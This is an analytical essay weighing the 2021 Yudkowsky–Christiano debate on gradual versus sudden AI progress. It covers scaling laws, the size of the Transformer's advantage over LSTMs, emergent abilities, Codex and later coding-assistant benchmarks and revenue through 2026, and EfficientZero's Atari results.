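Four months before GPT-3 appeared, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported how error falls as models grow. They trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss, which is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. When developers divide a computing budget *C* well between model size and data, the loss is approximately

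*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.050, with *C*₀ = 3.1 × 10⁸

*C* is measured in petaflop/s-days, each about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Similar formulas hold for the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, and for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095. The network's proportions, such as its depth and width, made little difference.

By this formula, 100 times more computation multiplies the loss by 100^−0.05, or 0.79. Increasing computation from 36 petaflop/s-days to 3,600, which is close to GPT-3's total, lowers the loss from 2.22 to 1.77 and raises the typical probability assigned to the correct token from 11% to 17%. OpenAI found that GPT-3's loss was close to what the earlier curve predicted, so there was no jump on the measure Christiano had in mind.

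GPT-3 arrived about two years ahead of the trend in training computation. Computation for leading models was doubling about every six months, and at that rate a hundredfold increase, like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, takes 3.3 years. GPT-3 came 15 months after GPT-2. Higher spending accounts for the jump.

Kaplan and colleagues did get an important practical conclusion wrong. They calculated that the best model size grows as *C*^0.73 and the best amount of data only as *C*^0.27, advice that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects to the development of very large models such as GPT-3. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their formula, for a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens, is

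*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

No model can remove the constant 1.69 from the loss, because text is not fully predictable. With GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the second term, for model size, is 0.06 and the third, for data, is 0.25, so the shortage of data added about four times as much to the loss as the limit on size. A smaller model trained on more text could have reached the same loss with a third of the computation. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models that Kaplan and colleagues had used. The curve was smooth, but extrapolating from small runs led developers to spend their money badly.

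### From a gap in error to a gap in computation

The scaling law also gives a way to compare two designs. Suppose that with the same budget a Transformer reaches a loss of 2.60 and an LSTM reaches 2.73, which is 5% higher. If the LSTM improves with computation at the same rate, it needs *k* times the budget to catch up, where

*k* = (2.73 / 2.60)^(1 / 0.050) = 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.7

A 5% difference in loss is therefore equivalent to a nearly threefold difference in computation. Because the exponent is so small, the difference in computation grows much faster than the difference in loss. A 10% difference in loss is equivalent to almost seven times the computation, and a 20% difference to 38 times.

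Christiano took his factor of three from a graph by Kaplan and colleagues that plots loss against the number of parameters. He didn't say whether he meant three times the parameters or three times the computation. The difference matters because tripling the parameters lowers the loss by as much as multiplying efficiently allocated computation by 3^(0.076/0.050), or about 5.3.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that LSTMs did as well as Transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones. Yudkowsky asked whether the two lines converged at large enough scales. Christiano thought that careful initialisation and normalisation, which keep the numbers inside a network in a workable range, would let LSTMs keep up for longer. He added that probably nobody would run the full test, because a well-tuned LSTM would still be worse than a Transformer.

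### How large the Transformer's advantage was

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, most of them at the research institute Epoch AI, studied the Transformer's contribution in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a scaling law with an added term for progress over time to more than 200 published evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. They estimated that the Transformer improved performance as much as using 7.2 times the computation would have, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. This was about a fifth of the progress in methods since 2014, measured on a logarithmic scale.

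The same analysis is good evidence for Christiano's view of GPT-3. Ho and colleagues attributed about 93% of the improvement between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3 to larger models and more data, and only 7% to better methods. They warned, however, that this kind of accounting may understate the Transformer's contribution if the Transformer also made the extra computation worth buying.

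A later experiment suggests that it was. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same web text. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they found that the Transformer's error fell as *C*^−0.093 and the LSTM's as *C*^−0.067, where *C* is computation. The gap therefore widens with computation, which answers Yudkowsky's question about convergence. On these fits, the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. It grew from 7.9 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one. The researchers extrapolate an advantage of about 77 times at 2017 budgets and 352 times at 2023 budgets.

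The table converts these gaps into years. The third column uses the rate of improvement in methods that Ho and colleagues found, a doubling every 8.4 months. The last column adds the growth in computation, which doubled every six months.

| Estimate | Gap in computation | Years of progress in methods | Years of progress in methods and computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2021 | 3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
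| Ho and colleagues | 7.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 7.9 to 29 | 2.1 to 3.4 | 0.9 to 1.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2017 budgets | 77 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 budgets | 352 | 5.9 | 2.5 |

The trend in methods already includes the Transformer, so these figures are somewhat too low. Even so, Christiano was right that the Transformer was not a huge jump compared with continuing to make models bigger. The largest estimate in the last column is 2.5 years, compared with about ten years for the later versions of AlphaGo. But the Transformer was a single idea worth several years of ordinary progress in methods, much more than Christiano's factor of three implies.

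That factor now looks too low. It is just below Ho and colleagues' interval, and on Gundlach and colleagues' curves the gap shrinks to three only in runs smaller than any they fitted. But the higher figures are very uncertain. The largest Transformer in the experiment had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all the improvements they considered were together equivalent, by 2023, to using 3,360 times as much computation. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter moves that total to anywhere from 485 to 35,860.

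They also tested a plain LSTM, whereas Christiano was talking about one that researchers had kept improving. They acknowledged that better settings might narrow the gap. Their passages were only 128 tokens long, which probably helped the LSTM, since Kaplan and colleagues had found that it did worst far into a passage. But during training they passed the LSTM's error signal back through only 32 tokens, which makes connections longer than that harder to learn.

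*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, consistently reaches a lower loss than a Transformer with the same computation. This supports Christiano's suspicion that people had given up on recurrent networks early. It is weaker evidence for his number, because xLSTM arrived years after GPT-3 and its new kinds of gates and memory go well beyond fixes to normalisation.

Another of Christiano's comparisons has held up badly. He said that a refined version of mixture of experts, a design that uses only some parts of the network for each token, was about as large an improvement as the move from LSTMs to Transformers, then lowered this to "somewhat smaller". Yudkowsky was sceptical, and had reason to be, since Gundlach and colleagues took mixture of experts to be worth about a factor of two.

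Most other changes to the Transformer since 2017 each gave less than a twofold gain, and their combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate gains. In the estimate for 2023, the move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the total improvement on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that methods improve through long periods of refinement and occasional large changes of design, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to Christiano's. But the Transformer's benefit arrived gradually, as budgets grew.

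An important idea is harder to recognise early when its benefit depends on scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that some improvements to the attention mechanism did nothing for a small model, or made it slightly worse, because they need large amounts of computation to be useful. Yudkowsky had allowed for something similar when he said that a dangerous technology might at first bring no big jump on existing tasks and then scale much faster on others. Dependence on scale also favours rich developers. Baker's laboratory could nearly match AlphaFold 2 on a university budget, but a small group that copies a method that depends on scale gets only part of the benefit.

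### Abilities that appear suddenly

Even if loss falls smoothly, particular abilities may appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Arithmetic is one of the paper's examples. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got about half of two-digit additions right and less than 10% of three-digit ones. The full model got nearly all the two-digit additions right and 80% of the three-digit ones.

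Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often comes from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
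|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

Steady improvement in per-token accuracy looks like a long period of failure followed by rapid success if an answer counts only when every token is correct. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3's arithmetic partial credit for nearly correct answers, performance rose smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules, and they produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

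Their argument explains many sudden rises in measured performance, but a customer who needs a correct invoice can't use one that is almost correct. A model's internal progress may therefore not change what people can do with it, which is one of Yudkowsky's broken links. A gradualist can answer that the right measure would have shown the ability coming, which is what matters for getting a warning.

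Researchers still dispute how much warning there is before a new ability appears. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that performance on some tests stays at the level of guessing until a model's loss falls below a certain value, even when the scoring gives partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to predict when larger models would acquire it without that training. In the best cases, this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation. The computation used for training was growing about fourfold a year, so this is roughly one year's notice.

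Loss is much easier to predict than abilities. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. Christiano's confidence in the loss curve was therefore justified, but no one can tell from the curve alone which abilities a given loss will bring.

Yudkowsky's impression that things had clicked simultaneously also came partly from comparing two releases so far apart. OpenAI trained eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million parameters upwards, and their average score over 42 tests rose steadily with size. Microsoft had announced a smaller, less famous precursor with 17 billion parameters in February 2020. Someone who had used all of these models would have seen several smaller steps, although even the two largest versions of GPT-3 differ in size by a factor of 13.

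### What each expected to come next

In a conversation with Ngo that autumn, Yudkowsky conceded that GPT-3 counted against him to some degree. Ngo asked how strongly its "shallow pattern-memorisation" supported Christiano's view. Yudkowsky called it some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who had helped write the scaling-law paper at OpenAI and by then ran the AI company Anthropic. He thought Amodei's view was close to Christiano's. He counted GPT-3 in its favour because Amodei seemed to have made something like a prediction in advance, the sort of record Yudkowsky had asked Christiano for in the case of AlphaGo. Yudkowsky still didn't believe that anyone could get human-level performance by simply extending GPT-3's design to 300 trillion parameters and training it on 10 trillion samples.

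On 21 September Yudkowsky and Christiano came close to a testable disagreement. Christiano said that GPT-3 did not really get what was going on, and both men expected later systems to overcome this. Yudkowsky thought that would take a big architectural innovation and that what he called "Stack More Layers" would not be enough. Christiano expected more layers to be enough, perhaps with a change to the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. He saw no "core of generality" that GPT-3 was missing.

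Christiano listed possible changes and asked Yudkowsky how big he would consider each one. Yudkowsky considered layers that solve optimisation problems internally a big change, and was tempted to call mixture of experts a small one. He considered replacing attention with a lookup in a much longer text borderline. Three times the context would mean little, he said, but a hundred times would be "more of a game-changer". Christiano also suggested random internal actions trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method. Yudkowsky wasn't sure he was picturing it correctly, but said it sounded large.

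He complained that the forecast was hard to bet on, because developers would put any useful innovation into the next GPT whether or not it made a deep difference. He also admitted that he would not have recognised the Transformer's importance from a description before anyone had tried it, and Christiano didn't think anyone could have.

### The models of 2023 to 2026

By 2026 Christiano's complaint about GPT-3 no longer fitted the best language models, which can follow a long technical argument and find mistakes in their own work. The companies that make them publish little about how they are designed, so the clearest evidence comes from models whose designs are public. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a Transformer with 671 billion parameters. It differs from GPT-3 mainly in using mixture of experts and a more compact form of attention. Mixture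 of experts is probably a small change by Yudkowsky's own ratings.

Developers changed the training objective much more. In 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, a method that Christiano had helped to develop. People compared pairs of answers, a second network learned to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce answers that this network scored highly. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. That was a very large jump in human preference, but hardly any of it would show up in the loss that Kaplan and colleagues tracked. GPT-4, released in March 2023, combined this kind of training with far more computation than GPT-3 and already lacked much of the quality that Christiano described.

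The next change was to train models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI announced its first such model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published its method with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek had the model make several attempts at each problem and gave attempt *i* a reward *r*(*i*), mainly for a correct final answer. It then computed

*A*(*i*) = (*r*(*i*) − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

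Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. Nobody has to show the model how to reason, because reasoning that leads to correct answers becomes more common. DeepSeek used only this method to train R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-V3. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, with no change to the network's design.

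Gundlach and colleagues report a 2025 estimate, by Ho and a colleague at Epoch AI, that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in ordinary training computation. These models cost much more to run, however. At the rates in the table above, the gain equals about one year of combined progress, or a little over two years of progress in methods. R1-Zero's result suggests that the jump in mathematics, where a program can check the answers, was much larger than an average over many subjects shows.

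Christiano's forecast describes this history well. Developers made Transformers larger, trained them on more data and changed what training rewards. Yudkowsky's best answer is that the training of reasoning models resembles using reinforcement learning to train random actions, a change he had said sounded large. A reasoning model does generate its intermediate steps partly at random, and training reinforces the successful ones. But the steps are ordinary tokens, so the method needs no new architecture, and much of the progress had already come with GPT-4, before reasoning models arrived.

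Yudkowsky could also point to longer contexts. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, and by 2024 Google offered a model that could take in a million, nearly 500 times as many. In published designs, developers have extended the context mostly by computing attention more efficiently and changing how the network represents a token's position. Yudkowsky had said that an increase of this size could matter a great deal, but he was assessing a replacement for attention, and the models still use attention.

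The record to 2026 therefore favours Christiano on what it would take to get past GPT-3's obvious confusion. It is weaker evidence on whether a core of generality exists, because Yudkowsky thought a successor might pass a casual test of intelligence more by fooling people than by being smart. He expected a system with this core to improve very fast, so a long run of ordinary progress counts against him only if he would have expected developers to find the core by now.

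## Codex and later coding systems

GPT-3 could write simple programs, though OpenAI had not set out to teach it that skill. OpenAI tried to teach it deliberately with Codex, by training models of GPT-3's design on code. A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. Copilot went into limited preview in June 2021 and OpenAI published its paper on Codex in July, so Yudkowsky and Christiano had known about Codex for only weeks when they argued in September. They had to forecast what would happen next, which they did not have to do for AlphaGo or AlphaFold 2.

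Yudkowsky said Codex had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level, and he expected further jumps and some outside imitators. Christiano asked why he thought the level was high, since the models improved continuously with size and the first demonstration was "weak enough to be almost useless". Yudkowsky replied that the next-best coding assistant had not been useful. Christiano agreed but said Codex wasn't useful yet either, although it was a radically better demonstration.

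### How Codex compared with earlier models

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI built Codex by further training GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of Python files from public projects. Starting from a model already trained on English text made training faster but, to the researchers' surprise, did not improve the final result, so most of Codex's skill seems to have come from the code.

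To test it, they wrote 164 short problems by hand, a set they called HumanEval, because GitHub already contained answers to many published problems. Each problem describes a function in English, and a program runs the model's code against about eight tests. The researchers generated *n* = 200 answers to each problem, counted the number *c* that passed, and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would succeed:

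pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If 10 of the 200 answers to a problem pass, the model scores 5% on it with one attempt and 99.9% with a hundred. The table gives the one-attempt score averaged over all the problems.

| Model | Parameters | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | about 0% |
| Tabnine, largest free version | not given | 2.6% |
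| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% |
| Codex | 12 million | 2.0% |
| Codex | 85 million | 8.2% |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% |
| Codex | 2.5 billion | 21.4% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% |

From 25 million parameters upwards, each doubling of Codex's size added about three percentage points to its score, much as Christiano had said. Two earlier models, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, were trained on text that included 8% code. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, released them in March and June 2021, before the Codex paper. Anyone testing new models as they came out would have seen scores of roughly 0, 6, 12 and 29%.

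Yudkowsky specified that he was comparing Codex with assistants already in use, not with prototypes inside OpenAI. Tabnine was a leading product of that kind, and the largest Codex model solved eleven times as many problems as Tabnine's free version. The smaller Codex models, which fill the gap between them, were never products. Christiano expected such jumps between products, and said that usefulness would rise smoothly, with the size of each step depending on arbitrary decisions about when to release.

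Codex's other results support Christiano's low opinion of it. Chen and colleagues gave it descriptions that chained simple steps, such as converting text to lower case and then removing every third character. Each extra step cut its success rate by a factor of two to three. On APPS, a harder set of problems, it solved 4% of the introductory problems and 0.02% of the competition problems at the first attempt. It could solve 72% of HumanEval when given a hundred attempts at each problem, but a programmer without tests would still have had to find the correct answer among them.

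### The forecasts

Christiano expected Codex's value to be modest compared with what OpenAI had spent on research. He suggested that this value might quickly reach a starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year, as crappy coding assistants gave way to slightly less crappy ones. He also predicted that such assistants would greatly speed up programming before AI became overwhelmingly powerful.

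Yudkowsky would not rule out that Codex would stagnate for five years, or that it would leap ahead and reach mass adoption within two. He thought he might be talked into a bet where Christiano described a path for Codex and he took "literally anything else". Christiano preferred to set a figure and bet on whether the outcome would be above or below it, because he would be surprised by big jumps in value but not by commercial failure.

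Yudkowsky then suggested ignoring stagnation. Christiano would win if income from Codex grew as a smooth exponential, and Yudkowsky would win if it looked jumpier. They never agreed on how to measure this. Yudkowsky said that if he were to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as Codex. Christiano acknowledged that Codex was a slightly unfair test of Yudkowsky's view, because programmers might take years to adopt a tool even if its abilities had jumped.

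### Benchmarks after 2021

OpenAI reported HumanEval scores of 67% for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 90% for GPT-4o in May 2024. Scores rose by about 22 points a year from Codex to GPT-4o, and a straight line between those two models passes within about two points of GPT-4. These results show no sign of a jump, although by 2024 scores were too close to the maximum to leave much room for one. Three results from one company are weak evidence of a trend, and later models may have been trained on the answers, which had been public since 2021.

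SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton published in October 2023, comes closer to a programmer's job. The model receives a whole project and a real bug report, and has to change the code so that the project's own tests pass. The best model at the time solved 2% of the tasks. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had checked.

| Date | Model | SWE-bench Verified |
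|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | 49% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62% |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 73% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% |

Progress was very fast, but it came in steps of 8 to 16 points every few months, which fits Christiano's picture of assistants that get slightly better each time. The scores do not measure the model alone, because they also depend on the software that developers put around it to let it search files and run tests.

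According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, so a high score could reflect memory, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. PitchBook (2026) used a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, measures whether a project's maintainers would accept an AI's code change. This is a stricter standard than passing tests, since working code can still be badly written or hard to maintain. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. Because developers kept replacing old tests with harder ones, no single measure covers the whole period from Codex to late 2026,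 and benchmarks can't be used to calculate the size of any jump across it.

Programming contests allow a rough comparison with people. In February 2022, DeepMind announced AlphaCode, which performed at about the level of the median entrant in a set of online contests. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university competition, where the best human team solved 11. The contests differ, but AI had gone from average competitor to better than the best team in under four years, about half the time Go programs took to get from strong amateur to best human. This fits Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would move through the range of human ability faster and faster, but Christiano had also expected it to speed up, so the result only slightly helps to decide between their views.

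### Revenue and users

OpenAI withdrew general access to the original Codex models in March 2023 and reused the name in 2025 for an agent, a system that can edit files and run programs by itself. Copilot, which later switched to newer models, is the closest commercial successor to the system that Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed.

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, began selling Copilot in June 2022 for $10 a month and said that more than 400,000 people subscribed in the first month. Some were on free trials, but if only about a fifth of all the subscribers went on to pay, Copilot was already earning about $10 million a year. It had 1.3 million paying subscribers in January 2024 and 4.7 million two years later. The number of subscribers therefore grew about 1.9-fold a year, close to Christiano's doubling, though from a higher starting point. Revenue may have grown faster because businesses pay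 more per person.

Newer products grew much faster. Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, announced annualised revenue of $100 million in January 2025 and $1 billion that November, a doubling every three months. Anthropic opened its agent, Claude Code, to the public in May 2025. On 12 February 2026 the company said that Claude Code's annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the start of the year (quoted in Willison 2026).

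Only press figures are available for later months. 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, puts Claude Code's annualised revenue at over $6 billion at the end of March, over $10 billion at the end of April and over $14 billion by June. By these figures, annualised revenue doubled roughly every seven weeks from February to June.

Annualised revenue, or run-rate, is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so one good month can inflate it. Willison (2026) argued that Anthropic's company-wide figures were nonetheless believable, because the company gave them to investors and lying would have been fraud. Anthropic announced a run-rate of $47 billion in May 2026. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, gives its actual revenue for April to June as $11.6 billion, equivalent to $46 billion a year. These later accounts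 support the company-wide figures, but they don't confirm the press figures for Claude Code.

Use of OpenAI's new Codex grew rapidly at about the same time. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly users in early June, over six times as many as in February. About a fifth were not software developers. By October, 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) reported more than 40 million, but that figure also includes users of ChatGPT Work, a product for office tasks, so it can't be compared with the earlier one.

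### How far above Christiano's line?

Christiano gave no starting date for his forecast. The table assumes that Codex was earning the full $10 million a year in September 2021, which makes his line as high as his words allow. If revenue doubles every year, then

years ahead of the line = log₂(actual revenue / forecast revenue)

The Copilot figure assumes that every subscriber paid $10 a month.

| Date | Product | Annualised revenue | Christiano's line | Years ahead |
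|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Copilot | about $156 million | $52 million | 1.6 |
| November 2025 | Cursor | $1 billion | $179 million | 2.5 |
| February 2026 | Claude Code | $2.5 billion | $213 million | 3.6 |
| June 2026 | Claude Code | $14 billion | $269 million | 5.7 |

By June 2026, one product was earning about 50 times what Christiano's trend line projected. On his numbers, coding assistants would not have earned $14 billion a year until early 2032. To reach that level by mid-2026, revenue had to grow by an average factor of about 4.6 a year. He would have lost a bet on whether revenue would be above or below his figure.

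His guess did poorly, though it was a quick one that he introduced with "maybe something like". The result is also evidence of a jump if revenue rose well above the market's earlier trend. At the list price, Copilot was earning at least $0.16 billion a year in January 2024. By January 2026, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code together were earning about $2.8 billion a year, so revenue had doubled about every six months. At that rate, the three would have reached $5.4 billion a year in June 2026. Claude Code's reported growth brought the total to at least $15.6 billion, even assuming the other two did not grow.

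Revenue was therefore nearly three times the market's trend. Because the trend was so steep, this put revenue only about nine months ahead of it, compared with almost six years ahead of Christiano's guess.

These figures are evidence against the rate he guessed more than against the gradualist view, because weaker systems with large effects still came first, as that view requires. Copilot was a substantial business before Cursor reached $1 billion, and Cursor reached it before Claude Code grew fastest. Claude Code went from nothing to $2.5 billion in nine months, but its customers had been buying AI coding tools for years.

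Yudkowsky can reasonably claim that income was jumpier than a smooth exponential. Its doubling time fell from about six months to about two in the first half of 2026, which looks like a clear break in the trend. He had also named Codex as a likely source of such a jump. But he had treated stagnation as equally unsurprising, so he deserves only modest credit. Neither of his two examples happened. In 2023, two years after the debate, Copilot had many users but programmers had not adopted such tools everywhere, and progress did not stall for five years.

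Speed still affects how reassuring the gradualist view is. Claude Code's revenue grew 5.6-fold from February to June 2026, a rate that would multiply it by about 175 over a full year. Even if progress is smooth, people have little time to learn from weaker systems if stronger ones follow within a few months.

Growth on that scale did not last. A tracking firm cited by 虎嗅网 put Claude Code's growth at 5.2% over four weeks in the summer, or about 1.9 times a year. Anthropic's overall growth slowed too. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times the figure for a year earlier (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). But according to Sacra, its run-rate rose only from $65 billion in July to an estimated $80 billion at the end of October, or about 2.3 times a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the weak third quarter partly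 to ground lost to OpenAI and expected growth to pick up again.

### Why revenue is an imperfect measure of value

A further problem, which Yudkowsky raised in 2021, is that a company's earnings leave out the part of the gains from trade that customers get beyond the price they pay. If several companies sell similar assistants, competition holds prices down, and their earnings may be much less than the value they produce. He added that earnings might not change much even when the technology improves.

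Competition pushed prices down in 2026. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that when OpenAI announced 7 million users for its agents in July, Anthropic responded within hours by extending a promotional price and raising Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50%. Rijo (2026) describes a larger effect in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. If a new model cuts customers' cost per task by 40%, they have to buy 67% more tasks to keep the seller's revenue the same. Revenue could therefore stay flat while AI does much more work.

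This caution makes Christiano's figure look even lower, since the true value of coding assistants would be further above his line than their revenue is. It also makes revenue a weaker test of sudden progress, because competition could smooth out a sudden gain in usefulness, and a change in pricing or marketing could cause a sudden rise in revenue. However, Yudkowsky's prediction that earnings might barely respond to better technology did not come true, because demand grew much faster than prices fell.

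Revenue can also overstate a product's value when buyers misjudge how much it helps them. In early 2025, the nonprofit evaluator METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, mostly Cursor, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The trial was small and tested models that are now long out of date, but Cursor's revenue was already growing rapidly when the trial took place.

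## EfficientZero and learning Atari games from little data

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about the EfficientZero paper within days of its release. On 3 November 2021 Yudkowsky posted a link to it and wrote that, if true, it struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". EfficientZero had learned to play Atari games at about human level after two hours of practice at each. Yudkowsky thought it mattered more than most results because it improved on DeepMind's MuZero, which he considered the central contemporary model for approaching general AI.

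### The Atari 100k test

Atari games became a standard test of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, after DeepMind's DQN learned dozens of them from the screen image in 2015. DQN practised each game for 200 million frames, or about 925 hours. The Atari 100k test, which dates from 2019, allows only 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Programs usually repeat each action for four frames, so this comes to 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours of play. Researchers convert the result in each game to a common scale:

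(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play therefore scores 0%, and a human tester who has practised for about two hours scores 100%.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported a mean human-normalized score of 194% and a median of 109% for EfficientZero. It beat the human testers at 14 of the 26 games. Breakout and Demon Attack together account for 42% of the mean. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 points, the human tester 30.5 and EfficientZero 414.1, which is a normalized score of 1,432%. The median is the average of the normalized scores for Pong and Q\*bert, which rank 13th and 14th.

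### From MuZero to EfficientZero

AlphaZero plans by simulating moves with the rules of the game, which an Atari program doesn't have. MuZero, which DeepMind announced in November 2019, learns a substitute. One network turns the screen *o*(*t*) into a list of numbers *s*(*t*), called a state, and another predicts what an action *a*(*t*) will lead to:

*s*(*t*) = *H*(*o*(*t*))

*ŝ*(*t* + 1), *r*(*t*) = *G*(*s*(*t*), *a*(*t*))

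Here *r* is the predicted reward and *ŝ* is the predicted next state. Other networks estimate which actions look promising from any state and how many points will follow. MuZero then runs a tree search like AlphaGo Zero's, but through predicted states.

MuZero learns only from rewards, estimated values and the results of its own searches. Its training never compares the states it predicts with the states that actually follow. This works well with billions of frames, but two hours of play provide too few rewards for it to learn much about how the game behaves.

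EfficientZero makes three changes to MuZero. The first is training the networks to make each predicted state match the state computed from the next real screen. This gives the program hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step, even when there is no reward.

EfficientZero's second change is to predict the total reward over the next several steps instead of the reward at each step, because the exact timing of a reward can be hard to predict. When a Pong player is about to miss the ball, for example, it is easy to predict that the point will be lost soon but hard to predict the exact frame.

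The third deals with old experience. A program with little data has to reuse games that it played when it was much worse, and their later rewards say little about how it would do now. EfficientZero sets its target for the value of a position at

*z*(*t*) = Σ *γ*ⁱ *u*(*t* + *i*) + *γ*ˡ *ν*(*t* + *l*), summing from *i* = 0 to *l* − 1

where *u* is a reward from the recorded game, *γ* is slightly below 1 and gives later rewards less weight, and *ν* is the value that a fresh search finds at step *t* + *l*. For recent games *l* is five, and it shrinks as the recording gets older.

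Ye and colleagues removed the changes one at a time. The table also includes earlier methods.

| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |
| without the correction for old experience | 147% | 84% |
| without the prediction of total reward | 148% | 55% |
| without the comparison of states | 88% | 34% |
| SPR, 2020 | 70% | 42% |
| MuZero, in Ye and colleagues' version | 56% | 23% |
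| SimPLe, 2019 | 44% | 14% |

The comparison of states mattered most, and it was not new. In *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020) described SPR (self-predictive representations), the best earlier method on this test, which trained a program to predict its own later states up to five steps ahead. SPR used these predictions only to learn better states for a descendant of DQN, which estimates the value of each action directly, and not to plan. The researchers suggested, as future work, adding SPR's objective to a planner like MuZero, but said it was unclear whether this would make MuZero work with little data. EfficientZero showed sixteen months later that it would.

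### Why a ratio of scores is not a ratio of frames

An early version of the paper said that EfficientZero was 170% and 180% better than the previous best. Rohin Shah first read this as 1.7 and 1.8 times the old scores, then realised it meant 2.7 and 2.8 times. Yudkowsky objected that neither reading measured the gain. He wanted to know how many frames the earlier method would have needed to match EfficientZero's scores.

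Suppose an old method scores 70% after 100,000 steps and a new one scores 190%. The answer depends on how the old method improves with practice:

| How the old method improves | Steps it needs to reach 190% | Gain in sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to practice | 271,000 | 2.7 times |
| By 20 points per doubling of practice | 6.4 million | 64 times |
| Levels off at 150% | It never gets there | No finite figure |

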